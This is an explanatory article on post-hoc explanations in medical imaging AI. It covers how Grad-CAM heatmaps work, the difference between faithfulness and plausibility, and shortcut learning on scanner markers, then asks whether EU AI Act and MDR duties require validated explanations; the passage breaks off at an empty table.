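# Can explainability mandates be met when explanation methods lack validated reliability?

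## What is a post-hoc explanation, and what would make one reliable?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of an AI model's output that a separate procedure produces after the fact. In medical imaging it is usually a heatmap, or saliency map, laid over the image to mark the regions that the procedure scores as important to the output. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which include most AI medical devices, to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. Manufacturers often try to meet this requirement with post-hoc explanations. Before selling a device, they seldom test its explanations as carefully as its diagnoses.

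Suppose a radiologist opens a chest X-ray that the hospital's software has already processed. The software reports an 87% probability of pneumonia and shows a red patch over the right lung. This example is invented, but *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a real network that takes a chest X-ray and returns a probability of pneumonia and a heatmap.

The radiologist could take the patch to mean that the right lung is abnormal at that spot, that the network computed its 87% mainly from that part of the picture, or that it responded there to the same cloudiness a radiologist would look for. The patch may also just make the 87% seem better founded. Any of these impressions can be wrong while the patch looks the same. Even a perfectly placed patch would not settle the diagnosis, because pneumonia is a clinical judgement that requires symptoms as well as an abnormal X-ray.

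### Why the classifier needs explaining

CheXNet is a convolutional neural network with 121 layers, each of which passes small filters over the output of the layer before. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, rebuilt it to see how it would do at other hospitals, and counted 6,963,081 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with the file can read every parameter and redo the arithmetic by machine, but nobody can follow seven million parameters as a line of reasoning from picture to diagnosis.

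Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, applies the term "black box" both to functions too complicated for a person to understand and to functions that their owners keep secret. A commercial X-ray classifier can be both. The alternative is an inherently interpretable model, whose computation a person can follow. In Rudin's criminal justice example, a model of three rules that uses only age and number of past crimes predicts re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score that needs more than 130 inputs. A judge could apply the three rules on paper and would not need a separate explanation that might misdescribe them.

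Rudin argues that if a post-hoc explanation matched the model everywhere, it would be the model, and the original would be redundant. So any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, and the user can't tell where. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead.

That advice is easiest to follow when the data are a table of meaningful quantities, and harder when they are pixels. Rudin grants that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is more difficult to define there, but holds that designers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that has to be checked. For example, researchers had treated attention weights, which language models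 use to combine words, as a built-in explanation until later tests cast doubt on them.

### How Grad-CAM draws the patch

The most common way to make such a heatmap is Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced. It works on a wide range of convolutional networks without retraining or altering them.

The software first shrinks the X-ray to 224 × 224 pixels and runs it through the network. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps. Each is a small grid recording how strongly one learned pattern is present at each place in the image. A network of CheXNet's design has 1,024 of these maps, each with 7 × 7 cells. The symbol $A^k_{ij}$ denotes the value in row $i$ and column $j$ of map $k$.

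Next comes the gradient. Let $y$ be the network's raw score for pneumonia, before the final step that turns it into a probability. For every cell of every map, the software computes how much $y$ would rise if that cell's value rose slightly. Grad-CAM then averages these gradients over the $Z = 49$ cells of each map, which leaves one weight per map:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

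A positive weight means that more of the pattern raises the pneumonia score, and a negative weight means that more of it lowers the score. The method multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together cell by cell, and sets any negative total to zero:

$$L_{ij} = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

Suppose there are only two maps, with weights 0.5 and −0.3. In a cell where their values are 4 and 1, the total is 2.0 − 0.3 = 1.7, and the cell shows up warm. In a cell where their values are 1 and 3, the total is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, which is set to zero, and the cell stays blank. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative totals because they want only the regions that support the class in question. As a result, a region that counted against pneumonia looks the same as one that made no difference.

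Last, the software stretches the 7 × 7 grid to the size of the X-ray, interpolating between cells, and lays the colours on top. Each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels of the shrunken image, about 2% of the picture, so the red patch over the right lung may be two or three cells. Its smooth outline comes from the interpolation and adds no finer information. A cell's value can also depend on pixels well outside the square it covers, because the image has passed through so many layers of filtering.

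CheXNet used Grad-CAM's predecessor, class activation mapping, which takes the weights directly from the network's final layer. Selvaraju and colleagues show that the two methods use the same weights for networks that, like CheXNet, end by averaging each feature map and adding up the weighted averages. In these networks, the heatmap is arithmetically tied to the output, because the average of its cells, before the negative ones are removed, equals the pneumonia score apart from a constant.

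The method's maps are connected to the network's computation, but they show only which regions of an image contributed to the output, not how the network used them. Rudin illustrates this with a photograph of a dog, for which the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" and the map for "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

### The other families of explanation

Heatmaps get the most attention in this subject because most of the research uses them. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) found 51 studies in which clinicians had evaluated explanations of imaging AI. Of these, 37 used attribution methods, which score parts of the input for importance, including 20 that used Grad-CAM. Eleven used example-based explanations, six used concept-based ones and four used inherently interpretable models. Some studies used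 more than one kind. These counts cover only published studies, so the mix among devices on sale could be different.

SHAP is also an attribution method. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players, treating the input features as the players and the model's output as the payout. Roughly, it credits each feature with the average change in output when that feature is added to different combinations of the others. For a patient record, the features might be age, temperature and white-cell count; for an X-ray, they are usually patches of the image. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, note that the scores are sensitive to assumptions, such as whether the features are independent and which background data stand in for a missing feature.

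A counterfactual explanation is an altered input that would have changed the output, such as the same X-ray modified just enough for the classifier to call it normal. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used a similar approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, training image generators to make COVID-negative X-rays look positive and the reverse. The predictions of the classifiers under study reliably changed to match. Some of the alterations made medical sense, such as cloudier lungs, but others added or removed the lettered markers that show left and right. The designer decides what counts as a small change, and a different choice can give a different counterfactual.

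Example-based explanations show other cases alongside the new one. These cases may be the training images that most influenced the prediction, or stored prototypes that resemble parts of the X-ray. Ud Din and colleagues also classify counterfactuals as example-based. Radiologists are used to comparing images, but the model may not judge similarity the way they do.

Concept-based explanations use clinical vocabulary. One technique measures how much a user-defined concept, such as fluid around the lung, influences the prediction. Another, the concept bottleneck, is a network built to predict the concepts first and then compute the diagnosis from them, so it is close to an inherently interpretable model.

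### A heatmap is not a detection box

Some devices draw a box or outline around a suspected abnormality, which can look much like a heatmap on the screen. *Improving disease classification performance and explainability of deep learning models in radiology* distinguishes saliency maps, which developers add to a classifier during or after training, from models jointly trained to classify the disease and mark its extent. When the box is the device's own output, the developer can compare it with radiologists' outlines, and a misplaced box counts as an error in the device's measured performance.

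CheXNet was not trained on locations. Its labels were extracted automatically from radiology reports and marked only whether each image as a whole showed pneumonia, so its heatmap is a by-product of that training. Selvaraju and colleagues turned heatmaps of everyday photographs into boxes by keeping the pixels above 15% of the map's maximum and boxing the largest connected region. With one standard network, the top answer had the wrong object 30.4% of the time, and either the wrong object or a badly placed box 56.5% of the time. That was a good result for a network trained without locations, but it would be poor for a device that claims to find lesions.

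A well-placed box doesn't explain the 87%, because a network with two outputs may locate the cloudy area correctly and still compute the probability partly from something else.

### Four things "reliable" can mean

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. An explanation can match the model's outputs and still be unfaithful. Rudin imagines a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, without using race. Because race correlates with both in the data, someone could fit an explanation that predicts re-arrest from race and matches the model's predictions nearly every time. That explanation would be unfaithful because the model did not use race to make its predictions.

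Nobody can judge whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect tests. In an erasure test, they blank out the red patch and check whether the 87% falls, then blank out an uncoloured area and check whether the figure stays about the same. Such tests rely on assumptions, for example that different parts of the image contribute independently. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the available proxies may capture different aspects of it and their results can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to pass a strict yes-or-no test, so they call for measuring degrees of faithfulness,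 to judge whether a method is faithful enough for a given model and kind of input.

An explanation method is stable if it gives similar explanations for similar inputs and on repeated runs. LIME can fail on repeated runs because it fits a simple model to the classifier's responses to randomly generated variations of a case, and Sovrano and colleagues give it their lowest mark for stability. Grad-CAM has no random step, so for a fixed network its stability depends on whether the highlighted patch moves when the exposure changes a little or the patient stands slightly differently. If the patch moves and the 87% doesn't, Jacovi and Goldberg would count that against the explanation's faithfulness. But stability doesn't establish faithfulness, since a program that coloured the right lung red on every X-ray would be perfectly stable without revealing anything about the classifier.

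Plausibility is how reasonable an explanation looks to an expert. It is the easiest of the four to measure, because it only requires asking experts. In the developers' evaluation of *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM heatmaps. The maps scored 4.39 out of 5 for clinical plausibility, and 95% matched the expected region at least in part. All 100 came from X-rays that the model had classified correctly, so the result is good evidence that the maps look sensible when the model is right. The review did not test how the maps look when the model is wrong, or whether they are faithful.

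Utility is whether people decide better with the explanation than with the AI output alone. It may be the natural thing for a hospital to care about, but it is not evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a text classifier whose explanation highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights would show what the classifier used.

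### How the X-ray heatmap can pass one test and fail another

Zech and colleagues pooled X-rays from two institutions. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A network can therefore score well by identifying where an X-ray came from. The researchers trained a network to do this, and it correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images. Its heatmaps highlighted, among other areas, the metal marker that technicians place at the edge of the image.

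DeGrave and colleagues saw the same thing in COVID-19 classifiers, where heatmaps often highlighted the side markers. To check whether the heatmaps were correct, they swapped markers between positive and negative X-rays. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size, so the heatmaps were faithful in showing that the classifiers used the markers.

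Suppose the radiologist sees that heatmap, with the software reporting pneumonia at 87% and the red patch on a metal letter in the corner. The explanation is accurate and the fault lies in the classifier, but a reviewer scoring plausibility would mark the heatmap down because it looks absurd. A developer who chose among heatmap methods by asking clinicians which looked best would therefore tend to reject the one that had exposed the problem.

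In the reverse case, which is worse, the classifier relies on the marker but an inaccurate heatmap method colours the right lung. The radiologist sees a plausible reason for the diagnosis and no sign that anything is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg, writing about judges who use re-arrest predictions, suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

The patch can also be right about the location while the radiologist still draws the wrong conclusion. A red patch over the right lung may correctly mark the pixels that raised the score, but those pixels may have raised it because of traces left by the machine that took the picture. In the NIH images that Zech and colleagues sampled, an average of 35.7 of the 49 grid cells were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Traces of the scanner and the image processing appear across most of the picture.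 *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that models could still use cues to the data source after the researchers had cropped the X-rays to the lungs.

### Automation bias and appropriate reliance

The radiologist may distrust the system but still act on its 87% for lack of time. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, treat trust as an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire, and reliance as behaviour, which they can observe case by case. The distinction matters for heatmaps because, in the studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, they improved clinicians' opinions of the AI more consistently than they improved clinicians' decisions.

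Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. It is one cause of over-reliance, which Raees and Papangelis define as accepting incorrect advice. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the common definition of appropriate reliance as agreeing with the AI when its recommendation is correct and disagreeing when it is incorrect.

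Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether a heatmap helps people notice a classifier's errors. If the classifier is right on 90 of 100 X-rays, a radiologist who accepts every result scores 90%, which may be better than the same radiologist would do alone, but catches none of the ten errors. Another radiologist who correctly overrules the classifier on eight of those ten, and mistakenly overrules it on eight of the 90 it got right, also scores 90%. The total score doesn't show this difference, so experimenters have to include X-rays that the classifier gets wrong and count those separately.

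## Does the EU AI Act require AI systems to explain themselves?

The AI Act has no general rule requiring AI systems to explain each output. It requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output and use it properly, but how much explanation this requires is debatable. No article of the Act sets a test of whether an explanation is faithful. The transparency requirements do not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028.

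The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts most of its duties on the provider, the maker that places a system on the market, and the deployer, the professional body that uses it. In the X-ray example, the provider is the manufacturer of the pneumonia software, and the deployer is the hospital that employs the radiologist.

### How a medical device becomes high-risk

Most medical AI becomes high-risk by meeting two conditions in Article 6(1). The system must be a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require a third party to assess the product before sale. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* confirms that a system must meet both conditions. Annex I includes the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) and the parallel regulation for laboratory tests on samples such as blood (IVDR).

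Under the MDR, software can itself be a medical device, so the pneumonia classifier counts as a product even though it isn't part of an X-ray machine. Its risk class determines whether a third party must assess it. The MDR puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. A manufacturer can't sell a class IIa device until a notified body, an independent assessment organisation, has certified it. Manufacturers can declare most class I devices compliant themselves, so AI in those devices usually falls outside the high-risk rules.

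The classification therefore depends on the device's intended purpose, which is the use its manufacturer claims for it, and not on how hard the model is to understand. An opaque network and an inherently interpretable model sold for the same purpose would normally be subject to the same transparency duties.

Under Article 43(3), which the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reworded in July 2026, the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the ordinary device assessment. A notified body will therefore usually be the first to judge whether a device is transparent enough. An organisation that already assesses medical devices can also check the AI requirements if an authority has reviewed its independence and competence, but it must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 2028.

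### What the manufacturer must tell the hospital

Article 13 sets out the main transparency duty. In the European Commission's consolidated text dated 27 July 2026, it requires providers to make a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent" for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The type and degree of transparency must be suited to helping providers and deployers meet their other duties under the Act. Transparency is therefore measured by what deployers can do with it, and knowledge of the model's inner workings counts only as far as it helps them.

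Article 13 also requires the instructions for use to state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy found in testing, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could lower that accuracy or create a risk to health. Two other items are required only "where applicable". They are the system's technical capabilities "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output" (point 13(3)(b)(iv)) and information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately (point 13(3)(b)(vii)).

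For the pneumonia software, point (iv) means the instructions must describe the heatmap, because the manufacturer offers it as an explanation. Point (vii) would cover what the 87% means, which a heatmap can't show. That depends on how common pneumonia is at the hospital, and the rates at Zech and colleagues' two institutions were 34.2% and 1.2%.

Suppose 87% is the correct probability at the hospital with the higher pneumonia rate. The odds of pneumonia for this patient are then 0.87 to 0.13, or about 6.7 to 1. Before anyone looked at the image, they were 0.342 to 0.658, or about 0.52 to 1, so the image multiplied the odds by about 12.9. If pneumonia looks the same on X-rays from both hospitals, the same multiplier applies at the other one. The starting odds there are only 0.012 to 0.988, so the image raises them to about 0.16 to 1, a probability of roughly 14%. A radiologist at the second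 hospital who took the 87% literally would be badly misled, even if the red patch was faithful.

### What the radiologist must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Its fourth paragraph lists five things the provider must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Point in Article 14(4) | The overseer must be able to | With the pneumonia software, for example |
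|---|---|---|
| (a) | understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | know that it performs worse on X-rays from portable machines, and notice if it starts flagging nearly everyone |
| (b) | remain aware of automation bias | remember that seeing "87%" first makes it easier to agree |
| (c) | interpret the output correctly | know what the 87% and the red patch each refer to |
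| (d) | decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | report the lungs as clear despite the 87% |
| (e) | intervene in its operation or stop it safely | switch it off and carry on reading X-rays |

The radiologist can have the powers in points (d) and (e) without an explanation. An "ignore" button would let the radiologist override the output, even if the screen didn't help them decide when to press it. To use that power well, the radiologist needs some reason to doubt the output, which may come from the X-ray itself, the patient's symptoms or the instructions.

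Point (b) is unusual because it writes a finding from psychology into the law. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether requiring awareness of automation bias is enough, since the bias also depends on how a system is designed and where people use it. A warning in the manual might satisfy the wording even if radiologists went on accepting wrong results as often as before, and point (b) does not require the provider to measure whether they do.

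Only point (c) mentions explanation tools. It requires that the overseer be able to interpret the output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". The words "for example" make these tools one option among others, and "available" suggests that some systems may have none.

Point (a) is a better argument for explanations, because some anomalies are hard to see in the output alone. Heatmaps revealed that DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 classifiers were using the side markers, which a radiologist would probably not have guessed from a percentage. But the manufacturer could also look for such faults before sale, for instance by testing the software at hospitals that use different markers. Article 14 allows both oversight measures that the provider builds into the system and measures that the deployer carries out, and it doesn't require heatmaps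 for either.

### What the hospital must do

Article 26 requires deployers, such as the hospital, to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also monitor the software according to the instructions. If it has reason to think that using the software as instructed could present a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

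These duties make the hospital depend on the manufacturer's instructions. If the instructions described the red patch as "the signs of pneumonia found by the AI", the hospital would train its radiologists to read it that way, and they would have no reason to suspect that it might mark a scanner artefact. Article 26 doesn't require the hospital to test the explanation method, and few hospitals could, since many of the tests need access to the model.

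### What the patient can ask for

The Act's right to an explanation is in Article 86. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

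But Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, which sets out sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and it excludes those in point 2, on critical infrastructure. The pneumonia software is high-risk through Annex I, so a patient has no right under Article 86 to an explanation of its part in the diagnosis. The same is true of most AI medical devices. Software that triages emergency patients is an exception, because Annex III includes that use. The hospital's duty under Article 26 to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them is also limited to Annex III systems.

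Even when Article 86 applies, it doesn't clearly require an account of the model's computation. A hospital might tell an emergency patient that software suggested a low priority based on pulse, temperature and reported symptoms, and that a nurse agreed. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European federation of consumer organisations (BEUC), argues that the information must let people challenge the decision effectively. To do that, the patient would at least need to know which facts affected the decision, in case one was wrong.

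The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date, and the July 2026 amendment did not change that date. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027, so the right to an explanation is formally in force before the rules that determine which systems it covers.

Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, takes that other law to be mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them.

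The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted those words in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check had rated the customer's finances as inadequate. The Court ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data to reach that result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because an ordinary person could not understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a form of counterfactual explanation. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides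 how much the customer may see.

The requirement to explain what was "actually applied" is closer to a faithfulness requirement than anything in the AI Act. A plausible explanation of the credit score would not meet it if the scoring had worked differently. But the Court did not say how to check whether an explanation is faithful, and a credit score calculated from a few named facts is much easier to explain than the output of a neural network that processes images.

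The ruling is also unlikely to help most radiology patients. The right in Article 15(1)(h) chiefly concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, and a diagnosis normally doesn't count as one if a radiologist examines the X-ray and writes the report. This could change if the radiologist's review became a formality. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21), the Court held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A patient could try the same argument against a hospital whose staff accept nearly every AI result, although it is uncertain whether the reasoning extends to diagnosis.

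### Must the system explain every output?

The Act can be read as requiring an explanation of each output. To "interpret" the 87% could mean understanding why the software gave that figure to this patient. Recital 27, part of the Act's non-binding introduction, describes transparency as allowing appropriate "traceability and explainability". The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, says the law is needed partly because people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, links explainability techniques to the main duty in Article 13 and to both points on explaining and interpreting outputs.

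The guide describes techniques that can help a provider comply, but the binding text doesn't require every provider to use them. Article 13(3)(b)(iv) requires the instructions to describe any capability the system has for explaining its output. Because this requirement begins with "where applicable", it is hard to read as an order to build such a capability. Article 86 also shows that the legislators wrote "explanations" when they meant to give someone a right to them, and they did not use the word in Article 14.

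The drafting history supports this reading. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed that Article 13 require providers to use all technical means available, according to the state of the art, to make a system's output interpretable. Parliament also wanted users to know in general how the system worked, so they could explain its decisions to the people affected. The final Act contains neither provision.

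A duty to explain every output truthfully would also keep many AI systems off the market because, according to the Commission's overview, people often can't find out why a system produced an output. Rudin might welcome that result, at least for high-stakes decisions. But the practices the Act expressly bans don't include selling opaque diagnostic networks.

On a narrower reading, the manufacturer only has to provide enough information for the hospital to use the output properly. Doctors already read laboratory results this way. To interpret a raised potassium level, a doctor needs to know the normal range, how often the test is wrong, and that damaged blood cells in the sample can cause a false high reading, but not how the analyser arrived at this particular number. Similarly, a manufacturer could supply the pneumonia software without a heatmap and explain what the percentages mean at different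 hospitals, which patients the software was tested on, and when it tends to fail.

This reading fits the wording of Article 13 best, but general information may not be enough for every device. A radiologist who knows that the software is wrong on ten X-rays in a hundred can't tell from that whether the current X-ray is one of the ten, but can still look for pneumonia independently. An independent check is much harder when a system predicts a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from a mammogram that looks normal, because there may be nothing visible to check. The doctor then has little basis for overriding a particular prediction, although Article 14(4)(d) is meant to make that possible. Article 13's "appropriate type and degree" of transparency could therefore mean more explanation for the risk predictor than for the pneumonia classifier.

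### Do technical standards decide how much is enough?

A third view is that Articles 13 and 14 are deliberately general and that technical standards will determine what manufacturers have to do. Much EU product law works this way. The Commission asks the European standards organisations, mainly CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard for a legal requirement. If the Commission approves the text, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and the text becomes a harmonised standard. A manufacturer that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat the product as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

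Manufacturers can prove compliance without following the standard, but most prefer the presumption because it is more predictable. A standard on transparency could therefore influence heatmaps more than the wording of Article 13 does. If the standard required manufacturers to test faithfulness by a set method, most would do so, but if it required only a description of the heatmap in the manual, a manufacturer could gain the presumption without testing the heatmap.

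JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, has drafted a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1), but a draft does not create a presumption of conformity. In the Digital Omnibus, Parliament and the Council gave the delay in standards as a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. They also told the Commission to request further documents to help manufacturers comply with both the AI Act and product laws such as the MDR. If suitable standards are missing, the Commission can adopt common specifications under Article 41.

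Official guidance has been slow as well. Under Article 6, the European Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on which systems are high-risk. It released its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) for comment in May, three months after the deadline. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which include the transparency and oversight duties.

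Standards and guidelines can fill in the details, but they can't change what the Act requires. The Court of Justice has final authority over what "interpret" means, and a standard that let manufacturers leave hospitals unable to use an output properly would conflict with Article 13. The view that standards will settle the matter is therefore compatible with the reading that providers owe enough information for proper use. It is mainly about who will decide how much information is enough.

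### Does any article require a faithful explanation?

None of these articles mentions faithfulness or sets a way of measuring it. Four provisions could still catch a misleading heatmap.

Article 13(2) requires the instructions to contain "correct" information. If they claim that the red patch on a heatmap shows what the AI based its result on, the manufacturer should be able to show that this is true. More cautious instructions might call the patch "an area that may be of interest", which is so vague that it could hardly be incorrect. Because the article regulates what the manufacturer claims about the heatmap, the manufacturer can comply by claiming less.

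Article 14's requirement that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly is harder to avoid in this way. An unfaithful heatmap can mislead a radiologist about why the software reported pneumonia, even if every sentence in the manual is true. A notified body could object on that ground, but the manufacturer could reply that the output is the 87%, which radiologists can interpret correctly without knowing how the network produced it.

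Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and manufacturers must declare the accuracy they measured. If a heatmap is an output of the system, its accuracy arguably has to be measured and declared too. But Article 15 doesn't define accuracy for an explanation. A manufacturer might report how often the red patch overlapped an area radiologists had outlined, which would measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

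The most promising provision may be Article 9, on risk management. Providers must test high-risk systems for compliance with the Act's requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 14, using metrics and thresholds they set beforehand. If a manufacturer relies on a heatmap to make a system's output interpretable, a notified body could reasonably ask for evidence that the heatmap does so. But the Act lets the manufacturer choose the metric, so the notified body might accept a survey in which clinicians rated the heatmaps as sensible.

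All four provisions apply more strictly to a manufacturer that supplies an explanation than to one that doesn't. A company that doubts its heatmap could remove it, rewrite the instructions to focus on error rates and known limitations, and have less to prove. For a chest X-ray classifier, that may be better for patients than an untested heatmap, but it might leave a doctor using the breast cancer risk predictor with no basis for judging its prediction.

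### Why the duties do not apply until August 2028

Medical devices were originally due to come under the high-risk rules on 2 August 2027. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus, delayed this to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk through Annex I. Annex III systems now have until 2 December 2027. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 and did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14, 26 or 86.

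Many devices won't have to comply even in August 2028. The Act applies to a system already on the market before that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The amendment makes clear that this exemption covers a whole type and model. If the manufacturer of the pneumonia software lawfully sells one copy in July 2028, it can keep selling the same version to other hospitals without meeting Article 13. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, which could affect publicly run hospitals. The text doesn't specify whether replacing the heatmap method without changing the classifier would count as a significant change.

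The Commission may also narrow the duties before they start. A new Article 2(13) requires it to adopt, by 2 August 2027, measures specifying where requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 can be limited because a product law already gives equal or better protection. That range includes Articles 13 and 14, so the Commission could limit the transparency duty for medical devices if it concluded that the MDR already protects patients at least as well and if the overall level of protection did not fall.

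### Will medical devices stay under these rules?

Among products covered by the laws in Annex I, the AI Act's high-risk duties apply in full only to those under Section A, which includes the MDR and the IVDR. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products under Section B. These products can still be classified as high-risk, but Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not bind the companies that make them or the organisations that use them. Equivalent requirements have to come from the relevant product law.

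The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published in December 2025, would simplify medical device law and move the MDR and the IVDR to Section B. Parliament backed the same move in its negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus. According to Medical Device Network, a trade publication, members supported it by a large majority on 26 March 2026.

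The industry association MedTech Europe welcomed that vote. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, it argued that makers of AI for cancer pathology already have to demonstrate clinical validity and monitor their products under the MDR, so a separate procedure for the AI would repeat that work without adding a meaningful safety check. Health Action International, which campaigns on access to medicines and patient safety, took the opposite side in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026). It warned that devices would keep the "high-risk" label without meaningful high-risk obligations, and that copying AI Act requirements into device law would not close the gap.

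The final Digital Omnibus moved only machinery to Section B, so medical devices remain in Section A. It also addresses part of the industry's complaint, since Article 43(3) provides for a single assessment of the device and its AI. The remaining dispute is whether the AI Act's requirements add anything to the MDR's. They seem to add something on explanations, at least on paper, because Article 14 expressly requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly and remain aware of automation bias.

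The Commission's December 2025 proposal, however, is a separate bill and is still pending. Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, as the Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reported. The same day, the German testing association TÜV-Verband, whose members include companies that earn money from independent checks, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer such checks could create new risks for patients. A device that no longer needed third-party assessment would also stop being high-risk under Article 6(1), even if the MDR stayed in Section A.

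The full Parliament is due to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026), and the Council must also agree before anything changes. If the final law moves medical devices to Section B, the AI Act's transparency and oversight duties may never apply to them directly, and manufacturers' obligations on explanations would depend on device law.

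## What evidence must a medical device have, and does it cover the explanation?

Device law requires manufacturers to show that a medical device is safe and does what they claim. This evidence covers an explanation only if the manufacturer makes a claim about it or treats it as a possible source of harm. A classifier can therefore reach the market with strong evidence for its diagnoses but little for the heatmap meant to explain them. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has recommended that manufacturers validate explanation tools, but only in a non-binding draft.

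### Evidence follows the claim

The same network can need very different evidence depending on its intended purpose. If a manufacturer sells the pneumonia software to move suspicious X-rays up the reading list, it has to show that the software picks the right X-rays. If it sells the software to help radiologists detect pneumonia, it has to show that they benefit from using it. If the software is meant to report X-rays without a radiologist, the manufacturer has to show that the software is accurate on its own.

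The MDR defines a device's intended purpose by its label, instructions and sales material as well as its clinical evaluation, so a promise in a brochure helps define that purpose. Article 7 also forbids manufacturers from misleading users, in words or pictures, about what a device does.

A manufacturer could describe the red patch as "the location of the pneumonia", and could check that claim against radiologists' outlines. Or it could describe the patch as "the areas that most influenced the result", which it would have to check against the network. As with the instructions under Article 13 of the AI Act, a vaguer description would leave less to check.

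### The three parts of an EU clinical evaluation

Every device sold under the MDR needs a clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer collects and assesses clinical data on the device's safety and performance, and keeps doing so after sale. The main guide for software is *Guidance on Clinical Evaluation (MDR) / Performance Evaluation (IVDR) of Medical Device Software* (2020), from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the EU's member states. The guidance is not legally binding. It divides the evidence into three parts, which apply easily to the 87% but not to the red patch.

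| Part | What the manufacturer shows | For the 87% | For the red patch |
|---|---|---|---|
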